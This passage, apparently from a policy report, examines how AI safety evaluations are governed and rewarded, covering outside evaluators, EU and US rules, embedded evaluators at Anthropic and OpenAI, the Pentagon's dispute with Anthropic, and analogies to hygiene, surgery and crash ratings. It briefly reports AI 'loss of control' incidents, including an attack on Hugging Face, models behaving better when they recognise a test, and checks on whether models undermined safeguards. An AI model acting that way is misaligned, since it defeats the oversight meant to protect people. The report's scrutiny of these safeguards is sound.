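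CAISI also compared the models' costs and technical skill, and counted how often they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, announced that American AI "dominates". The jailbreak result is strong evidence of a weakness in DeepSeek's models, because the gap is too large to be chance and anyone can download the models and repeat the test. But an American agency chose to test a foreign rival and decided what to measure, and a Chinese agency could choose measures on which DeepSeek would come first. American developers can also withhold early access to their models if CAISI embarrasses them, whereas CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without the company's permission.

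An international network could make such comparisons fairer. AISI reports that the network's members are institutes in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but its name now refers to "advanced AI measurement, evaluation and science" instead of "safety". Members met in Seoul in 2026, with companies and civil society groups attending.

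The network agrees on how to test models but doesn't approve them. According to AISI, members agree that others should be able to replicate a reported result, and that evaluators should check the transcripts for errors and decide whether they are measuring a model's best possible performance or its performance in ordinary use. Canada's ISED adds in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should explain how far their results apply beyond the test. If several countries used the same published method on the same model, a reader could at least see whether the results depended on which country ran the test.

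### Independent evaluators

Small nonprofits do much of the outside testing. METR and Apollo Research test models themselves, and METR also reviews developers' own risk assessments. AVERI, which the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, works on how audits should be done. It has proposed four levels of assurance based on how deeply the auditor has looked, which would keep a company from advertising a brief review as a more thorough one.

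METR's early work shows how informal the field was until recently. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes that work, with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, as informal pilots for which companies provided some non-public access and computing credits. METR wanted to correct the belief that it already had formal oversight of the leading laboratories, a belief that would have given developers credit for an audit nobody was carrying out.

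METR now publishes reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. For the February 2026 report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed, among other things, whether Anthropic had given enough information to support its main claims. METR also tried to mark every conclusion that relied on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests of research ability and a survey of how staff used its models. METR didn't examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of its report, so readers have to trust METR's assessment of the evidence and Anthropic's decision to withhold it.

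The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, is trying to set common terms for outside evaluations. Its standard AEF-1 lists minimum conditions, which makes an evaluator's working conditions easier to judge, as STREAM does for a developer's tests. Evaluators also published an open letter in September 2026. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The signatories asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. None of these groups can make a developer accept its terms, and any developer may look for an evaluator that asks for less.

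### What the law requires

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. One way to show that they comply is to follow a code of practice, which 13 independent experts finished drafting in July 2025 with comments from about a thousand participants. Most leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories agree to outside evaluation of their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

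The second exception matters because the EU hasn't settled who counts as a qualified evaluator. The European Commission has invited experts to a workshop to help its AI Office develop requirements for evaluators' independence and qualifications. Until those requirements are finished, a developer and the Commission can disagree in good faith about whether a suitable evaluator exists. The full risk reports go to the AI Office rather than the public, so even a thorough evaluation may do little for a developer's standing outside the Commission.

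Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers make the code more attractive, because a signatory knows what the Commission expects.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators, but doesn't require them to hire any. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The value of such audits will depend on who chooses the auditor and how much of its report the public can read. Another idea from California is a registry of AI auditors. A registry helps buyers find an auditor and check for past complaints, but a listing is weak evidence of competence unless auditors have to pass a test to join.

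States can also act after something has gone wrong. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can force a company to hand over internal documents, which scorecard publishers and voluntary auditors cannot do. But a trial takes years and concerns only the company being sued.

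### The White House accord

The US federal government has left auditing to the companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking during training and use;
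- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that reads both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Trump's AI accord calls for auditors, in a structure similar to the one public companies have long used for their accounts. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord creates no penalties, supervising agency or certification process. It also doesn't name the auditors or set out what they must test. Trump called it "morally binding". In June he had ordered a voluntary system in which the government itself would examine advanced models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move in the opposite direction.

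A developer can truthfully say it has met the accord's third commitment whether the investigation was deep or brief, so every signatory gets the same credit for work of very different quality. But the accord did establish that a leading company should have an outside auditor, and six companies will now find it awkward not to have one.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, at the beginning of February 2027.

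The force held its first meeting at the end of October. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its task as considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, one of the force's vice chairs, heads the Federal Trade Commission and has opened an investigation into several AI companies. He has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that shut out competitors. If the force follows his view, developers will probably face more lawsuits over particular harms and have no official safety certificate.

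### Embedded evaluators

Outside testers used to get a model shortly before its release, after training had ended. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before the public sees it. The danger depends on the company's monitoring and rules as well as on the model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's, could examine all of this.

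On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But according to The Indian Express, both companies were still negotiating for strict control over publication on 5 October, because they feared that trade secrets would leak to rivals. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

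Ten days later Anthropic announced that METR had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic has created three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, after redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, which has similar publication rights and much wider access. Anthropic keeps METR's embedded team separate from METR's other staff, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material.

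OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ from one another and from Anthropic's.

| Evaluator and company | Size or length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | six people | roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | no veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions |
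| SecureBio at Anthropic | review of one chapter | evidence on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | six people for four months | selected models, training data and approved staff | two reports, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | six weeks | a handful of models and selected alignment tests | one report, on released models only, after redactions |

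METR will also study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the study would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting, since it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

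Critics object most to the limits on whom evaluators can talk to. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" under which Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages either. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI answered that evaluators could ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

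Information an evaluator learns in conversation may also stay private. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a safety monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from computer logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence that supports the finding.

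*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will study at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but can't publish results about such models. If the worst dangers arise before release, the most important findings may go only to OpenAI and the safety committee of its foundation's board, which will receive the complete report. The committee could still act on them, so the work may make the models safer without giving outsiders any reason to admire or blame OpenAI.

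Transluce states that its access isn't "employee-like" and will report which requests OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz reasonably argues for being glad that OpenAI let good evaluators in when it had no legal duty to, but he insists that it hasn't yet kept Altman's promise. Anthropic has come closer with METR, but it too gives its newer evaluators much less access.

Embedded evaluators are unlikely to produce a ranking soon, because each team studies different questions under different terms. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a possible remedy, which is for evaluators to test a developer's specific safety claims and publicly report whether the evidence supports them. One claim Apollo will test at OpenAI is that models haven't tried to undermine their developers' safeguards during internal use. If Anthropic and Google let someone test the same claim with similar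 access, readers could compare the results.

### Who pays and who can shut the door

Governments pay for their own institutes, but other evaluators need other funding. Anthropic will pay directly for the work of its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That money could train far more evaluators than charities can afford to train. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. The evaluators' open letter argues that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses. Anthropic's own *An update on independent evaluators*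 (2026) requires independence and rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company.

Most nonprofit evaluators rely on donations. Transluce, for example, takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and office space. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says the field needs "a viable business model". Donors can change their minds, and a few nonprofits can't inspect every model at every leading company.

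Evaluators funded by donations can still have conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced money and staff through the AI Evaluator Forum's members. He found that wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and that people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of one member, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and worked at a charitable funder of AI research. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would trust an oil industry inspector with such connections.

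The problem of appearances he identifies is real, and it matters because an evaluator is useful only to people who believe it. But he gives no example of an evaluator softening a finding to please a donor, and most people who understand advanced models have worked near the companies that build them. Publishing each team's connections, which METR's own conflict-of-interest policy allows for, would let readers judge case by case.

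One possible solution is a common fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into it, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. An evaluator that criticised one company would then be less likely to lose its income. However, all the contributors would have an interest in lenient tests, so somebody other than the developers would have to choose the evaluators.

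Evaluators' dependence on access may be harder to fix than their dependence on money. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days there but needed six over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually had. But The Indian Express reports that they also admitted the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they wrote and edited the report.

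Employees can feel the same pressure. Before announcing its programme, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. The other, Mikita Balesni, reported that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An evaluator working in a company's offices learns less if employees think they could be fired for talking to it.

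Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the regulator, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings. METR can publish criticism of Anthropic without permission, but it has no legal right to stay embedded afterwards.

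## Whether buyers, investors, staff and governments reward a good result

Outside evaluators can make a safety result believable, but that doesn't mean anyone will reward it. The evidence that anyone does is thin, consisting mostly of interviews, companies' own statements and one episode in early 2026, when the American military cut off Anthropic over the limits it had placed on its models. Economists have measured the effects of published quality ratings more carefully in other fields, such as restaurants and surgery.

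### People who choose models at work

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who used benchmarks in their work or had decided against them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. All of them used scores to compare models, but a bad score usually had more effect than a good one. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. In universities, a better score was often success in itself, but one software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to, because of a benchmark.

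Product and policy staff were even more cautious about relying on public benchmarks for safety. One man built safety tests for a company that had its own policy on acceptable answers, so no public benchmark could check whether a model followed it. A doctoral student working on medical AI had found that multiple-choice questions were a poor guide to how a model would do in a clinic. Hardy and colleagues explain such doubts with a theory that people adopt a technology when they find it easy to use, see others they respect using it, have the equipment for it and expect it to help them. Public benchmarks met the first three conditions, but people outside research often didn't expect them to help with a real decision.

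These interviews date from September 2024, and the researchers recruited some participants through their own contacts. Many of the participants built or adapted models rather than buying them. More recent interviews by Li and colleagues suggest the same conclusion. If a low score can rule a model out but a high one doesn't get it chosen, a developer has good reason to avoid being worst but little reason to be best, and a certificate creates much the same incentive.

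### Business customers

eWeek advised procurement teams to ask AI developers for current evaluation results, independent tests where they exist, plans for handling incidents, and an explanation of any change in their safety commitments. This doesn't show that buyers follow the advice or pay more for better answers.

Anthropic, the developer with the best safety grades, has also been winning customers, but Ramp's sales data can't show whether they came for safety, better programming tools or something else. Ramp sells expense-management software and tracks which AI companies its business customers pay. Its *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that 34.4% of them paid Anthropic in April 2026 and 32.3% paid OpenAI, the first time Anthropic had led. Anthropic's share had quadrupled in a year of steady monthly gains. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*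 (2026) noted that Ramp's own economist published a list of reasons to remain pessimistic about Anthropic on the same day.

Researchers could separate these motives by offering buyers the same model at several prices, with safety grades assigned at random, and measuring how much more buyers would pay for a better grade. Good evidence of this kind is hard to find for advanced AI models.

As a large customer, a government can make a model's behaviour a condition of sale. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order doesn't reward developers for making models that resist jailbreaks or for good results on dangerous-capability evaluations.

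### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the clearest case of a customer reacting to a developer's safety position, the developer lost the customer. The US Department of Defense began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September, the department insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic claims that it then dropped all but two restrictions, those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

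In February 2026 the department threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless the company allowed unrestricted use of Claude. The designation would also stop defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the military. Anthropic refused. On 27 February it lost its contract, worth an estimated $200 million, and OpenAI announced a deal to replace it on classified systems. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

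The department sent formal notices on 4 March under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. A federal judge in California suspended one designation in March and struck it down in August, ruling that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Washington court's majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but thought the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block a task the military considered necessary. This matters to any developer that hopes to gain standing through safety,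 because a safety test might give a model credit for refusing such a task, while this customer saw the refusal as evidence that the supplier could interfere with its operations.

The ruling applies to Defense Department work and doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the court had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign suppliers to cover nearly every contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably hear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The department had stopped using Claude by then.

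In court filings in March, Anthropic's executives described what the Pentagon's blacklisting could cost the company, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. They expected to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from the Pentagon immediately, and thought the government's actions could reduce the company's total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. They said more than 100 business customers had written in alarm. A financial technology company had halved a $10 million contract because of the "situation" with the Pentagon, and a partner working for the Food and Drug Administration had switched to a rival model.

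These figures are a litigant's estimates, and Anthropic needed to show serious harm to get the designation suspended. In October it still told the appeals court that the blacklisting had cost it billions. It was more guarded in its share prospectus, telling investors that it "may experience material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Prospectuses usually use such wording, so it doesn't show that the court figures were wrong, but nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

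The dispute also wasn't purely about safety. Anthropic had criticised the administration's AI policy for more than a year, and Trump called it a "Radical Left AI company" when he cut it off. The California ruling treated the punishment as retaliation for what Anthropic had said, while the Washington majority rejected that view. A developer on better terms with the White House might have kept the same two restrictions and been punished less severely. The other business customers' reaction is easier to interpret. They did not object to Anthropic's restrictions but feared being associated with a company the government had blacklisted.

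Governments have reacted to dangerous capabilities as well as to restrictions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to make sure it complied. An AFP report carried by NDTV says the controls lasted from 12 June to 30 June. The interruption was short, but it is another way a developer could be worse off for showing that its model is dangerous.

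### What consumers did

The public reacted to the Pentagon dispute within hours. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks mobile apps. On Saturday 28 February, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as the day before, and the number of one-star reviews in Apple's store rose by 775%. US downloads of Claude grew by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, so they doubled in two days. Claude reached first place in Apple's US store that Saturday, and on Monday it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

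Some of these numbers look more impressive than they are. Claude had already risen from 124th place in late January to the twenties by 22 February, before the final break. It had also just gained a feature for importing a user's history from other chatbots. Sensor Tower recorded a 13% fall in ChatGPT's daily US users on the Saturday, but people use some apps less at weekends, and compared with the previous week the fall was only 2%. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's.

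Later figures suggest that Claude kept part of its gains. Statcounter measures which chatbots send visitors to other websites. TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* (2026) reports that Claude's share of this traffic rose from 0.92% in January to a peak of 3.6% in one week of March, then fell to 2.66% in April. Statcounter's chief executive called it a useful case study in adoption driven by news. The April share was still nearly three times as high as January's.

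Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked representative samples of American adults which AI services they had used in the past week. Claude's share was 3.0% in the survey of 3–5 March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. Claude was the only service with a statistically significant rise, but the rise is no longer significant after correcting for having tested ten services. Only about 50 to 90 people in each survey had used Claude. Epoch AI doesn't attribute the rise to any event, because the surveys began after the first surge and didn't ask why people used a service.

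*Pathways to AGI* (2026) interprets the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and commercial interests may be better aligned than critics had assumed. That is plausible, but the event differed greatly from the publication of a safety score. Consumers saw a company give up a government contract in a public confrontation and a rival take its place the same day. They could follow the story without technical knowledge, and the company's sacrifice made its position more believable. American users could also imagine surveillance of Americans affecting them. A lower jailbreak rate has none of these advantages, and no similar surge seems to have followed the publication of one.

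Switching was also easy, since downloading a second chatbot takes a minute. In a panel of American subscribers studied by the data company YipitData, about 6% of those paying for ChatGPT in December 2025 were also paying for Claude. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* found that most of this group (72.5%) still subscribed to ChatGPT six months later, compared with 80.4% of the others. People who pay for two services may be more willing to shop around, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the dispute.

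### Investors and insurers

Because Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public, it had to explain to investors how safety affects its business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from Anthropic's own technology. The prospectus has more than 90 pages of risk factors. One of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, is that the company's brand and financial results could suffer if it fails to manage AI safety risks.

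A risk factor is weak evidence of what investors want, because companies list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. The document's tone may be more informative. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows Anthropic, found in a close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly in the filing, played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and tried to sound like an ordinary business. Anthropic also claimed that it would lose to its rivals unless it could use AI to improve AI. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic, which ranks first on the AI Safety Index, did not expect investors to pay extra for sacrifices made for safety.

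Its safety position hasn't kept investors away, however. By his account, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. At least one investor did object. 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., reportedly abandoned an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Growth alone may have attracted the other investors. The total doesn't show how much of the money, if any, was a reward for good safety results.

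Insurers have a more direct reason to care about safety results, since they pay when something goes wrong. So far, some have tried to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain policies. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, instead offers insurance for AI agents that pass audits and regular tests under its AIUC-1 standard. If insurers charged less for agents with better results, a finance department could see how much a better safety score was worth. But such policies mostly cover a business's own losses and liabilities, and no ordinary policy could pay for a catastrophe on the scale described in Anthropic's prospectus.

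### Staff

Skilled researchers are scarce, so their choice of employer could reward a developer as effectively as a customer's purchase. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that 80% of recent hires at Anthropic stayed for two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way.

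Anthropic's first place in staff retention fits the idea that staff reward safety, but Google DeepMind kept almost as many people despite much lower grades on the AI Safety Index. Pay, the expected value of shares and the quality of colleagues also affect whether people stay, and OpenAI's larger workforce gave it more people to lose. Individual cases are clearer evidence. Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, complaining publicly that safety had come second to "shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. He was reacting to what he had seen inside the company, and staff who know how a laboratory works need its published scores less than outsiders do.

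Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, claims that the institute's grades reach people inside the companies. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, he describes the index as "already having an impact in internal discussions". He notes that five of the nine companies answered the latest survey, after almost no interest at first. Tegmark has a stake in believing this, and answering a survey takes little effort, but a company that didn't care at all about its grade would probably not bother.

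### How the press reported the grades

Anthropic came first in the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, but most headlines treated the results as bad news for the industry. Axios reported that the winner had received "only a C+" and that the largest companies had weakened their commitments. eWeek's headline was that no major laboratory had done better than a C+. AFP reported in its opening sentence that Anthropic had the top score and that the industry was failing to address existential threats.

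Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, used Anthropic's first place in FLI's ranking against it. FLI's reviewers had criticised the company's "questionable military engagements", and news reports had linked its technology to an American strike on a girls' school in Iran. Dario Amodei had answered that he didn't know how the system had been used. Krishan asked what the other companies must be like if this was "the best student". The top grade made his story sharper than it would have been about a mid-ranked company.

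Readers could also get the wrong ranking. AFP's report put xAI seventh, just ahead of DeepSeek and Mistral, but a few paragraphs later it swapped DeepSeek and Z.ai, listing DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. With an error like this, a developer that rose from eighth to fifth could easily get no credit for the improvement.

Letter grades on an absolute scale partly explain this coverage. Arena publishes only relative ratings, so a developer can announce that it is first, and readers can't tell from the ratings whether first place is still poor. FLI's C+ shows both that the developer leads and that its result is poor. This is a more accurate picture if the reviewers are right about the industry, but it leaves the leader with less to advertise.

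A low grade drew attention too. Mistral had ignored FLI's survey, but it answered journalists who asked about its last place. It told Axios that the method penalised developers of open models, whose customers decide which safety controls to add. The company didn't promise to change anything, but it had to defend itself in public, which is the kind of reputational pressure FLI hopes for.

### Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles

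In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade for hygiene, on a card displayed in the window. An A required at least 90 points out of 100 at inspection, a B at least 80 and a C at least 70. Inspectors had visited restaurants before, but few diners saw the results.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) used the introduction of restaurant grade cards as a natural experiment. Cities within the county made displaying the cards compulsory at different times, and until then restaurants could choose whether to show them. They compared inspection scores, revenue and hospital admissions before and after the change. Scores rose, and diners began to respond to them. Revenue increased by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-related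 illness fell by about 20%.

The last finding is now in doubt. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis with more data and found that southern California had a huge salmonella outbreak before the cards arrived. Illness then also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, so the drop in Los Angeles looks like a recovery from the outbreak. Their criticism concerned illness, and the revenue figures remain good evidence that customers will reward a grade they can see. It is much less certain that the grade made people healthier, so even a score that influences customers may do little for safety.

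### Surgeons' report cards

New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and by surgeon in the early 1990s. Edward Hannan and colleagues (1994) found that New York's death rate after the operation, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992.

David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, suspected that surgeons might be improving their figures by avoiding the sickest patients. Statistical adjustment can't fully prevent this, because surgeons see signs of danger that aren't recorded in the data. A study of only those who had the operation would miss the patients surgeons had turned away, so the researchers followed all elderly Medicare patients who had a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had the operation. They then compared the two states with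 report cards to states without them.

After New York and Pennsylvania published the report cards, bypass patients there were healthier than before, relative to those elsewhere. Their hospital spending in the year before admission, which Dranove and colleagues used to measure illness, fell by roughly 4 to 5%. The chance of a bypass within a year of a heart attack rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from an average of about 13%, and the extra operations went mainly to healthier patients. Some very ill patients benefited from being sent to better hospitals, but overall, costs rose and sicker patients did worse. The researchers concluded that the report cards had reduced patients' welfare, at least in the short run.

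Few patients used the figures to choose a surgeon. Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein (1998) surveyed 474 people who had had bypass surgery in Pennsylvania. Only 12% had known about the state's report before their operation, and fewer than 1% both knew their surgeon's or hospital's rating and said it had much influence on their choice. Surgeons changed their behaviour anyway. A score can strongly motivate people through professional pride and fear of embarrassment even when buyers ignore it, and this can do harm if the measure is unfair to those who take on difficult work.

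### The first Euro NCAP crash ratings

Euro NCAP, a crash-testing programme supported by European governments and motoring organisations, published its first results in February 1997. It drove seven small cars into a barrier at 64 km/h, faster than the law would require, and rated how well they protected the people inside. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo did best, with three stars out of four, while the Rover 100, a 1980 design, got one star.

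Volvo's S40 earned four stars in July, after carmakers had attacked the programme and claimed that its standard was too severe for any car to do so. Sales of the Rover 100 collapsed, and Rover stopped making it before the end of the year. Other manufacturers soon found that a good rating sold cars. Renault advertised the Laguna heavily after it became the first car to earn five stars, in 2001.

This evidence is historical rather than experimental, and an old car like the Rover 100 might have disappeared soon anyway. But in these early years, a higher star rating did generally mean a safer car. Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall (2002) examined collisions between cars in Sweden and found that those with three or four stars were about 30% safer than those with two stars or no rating. Some carmakers later designed for the test itself.

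Euro NCAP also tested what happened to a pedestrian hit by each car, and published the result as a separate rating. Carmakers improved much more slowly on this rating. The first car to earn four stars for pedestrian protection was the Citroën C6 in 2005, eight years after Volvo had earned four for protecting occupants. This was partly because protecting pedestrians was a newer engineering problem. Buyers also had less reason to pay for it, since the people it protects don't choose the car. In 2009 Euro NCAP combined the results into one overall rating, so that a carmaker could no longer get top marks while neglecting pedestrians.

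### Which conditions carry over to AI

These cases suggest that customers reward a good safety grade when they can see it while choosing, would suffer the harm themselves, and can easily switch to a competitor. AI meets these conditions for only some dangers.

| Case | Is the grade visible when people choose? | Who bears the harm? | Is switching easy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | yes, in the window | the diner | yes |
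| Heart surgery | rarely | the patient | no, especially in an emergency |
| Cars, for people inside | yes, in advertisements and reviews | the buyer and passengers | yes, at the next purchase |
| Cars, for pedestrians | yes, but buyers paid less attention | strangers | yes, at the next purchase |
| AI, hijacked agents | sometimes, in launch posts | mostly the customer | depends on the product |
| AI, help with weapons | seldom, and hard to compare | mostly strangers | depends on the product |

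AI differs most from the restaurants in how visible the results are. A Los Angeles restaurant with a C had to post it in the window once its city adopted the rule, whereas an AI developer can usually leave a bad result out of its launch post. An app store could display a grade next to each chatbot, and a cloud provider could do the same for the models it rents out. Either would show the result to buyers who never open a system card.

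Most individuals can switch easily, as the events of February 2026 showed. An organisation that has built a model into its own software takes longer. The Pentagon needed about six months to replace Claude, even though it was determined to do so. A business without that motive might not think a slightly better safety grade justifies switching, but it could still consider the grade when it signs its next contract.

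The buyer's own exposure to harm is the hardest condition to change. For dangers that fall mostly on strangers, such as biological weapons, the pedestrian ratings are the better guide. Someone other than the buyer has to insist on such ratings. This could be a government, an insurer liable for harm to third parties, or a steward that includes protection of strangers in the grade customers already check for their own sake.

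## Whether developers copy, retreat from or refuse the measures

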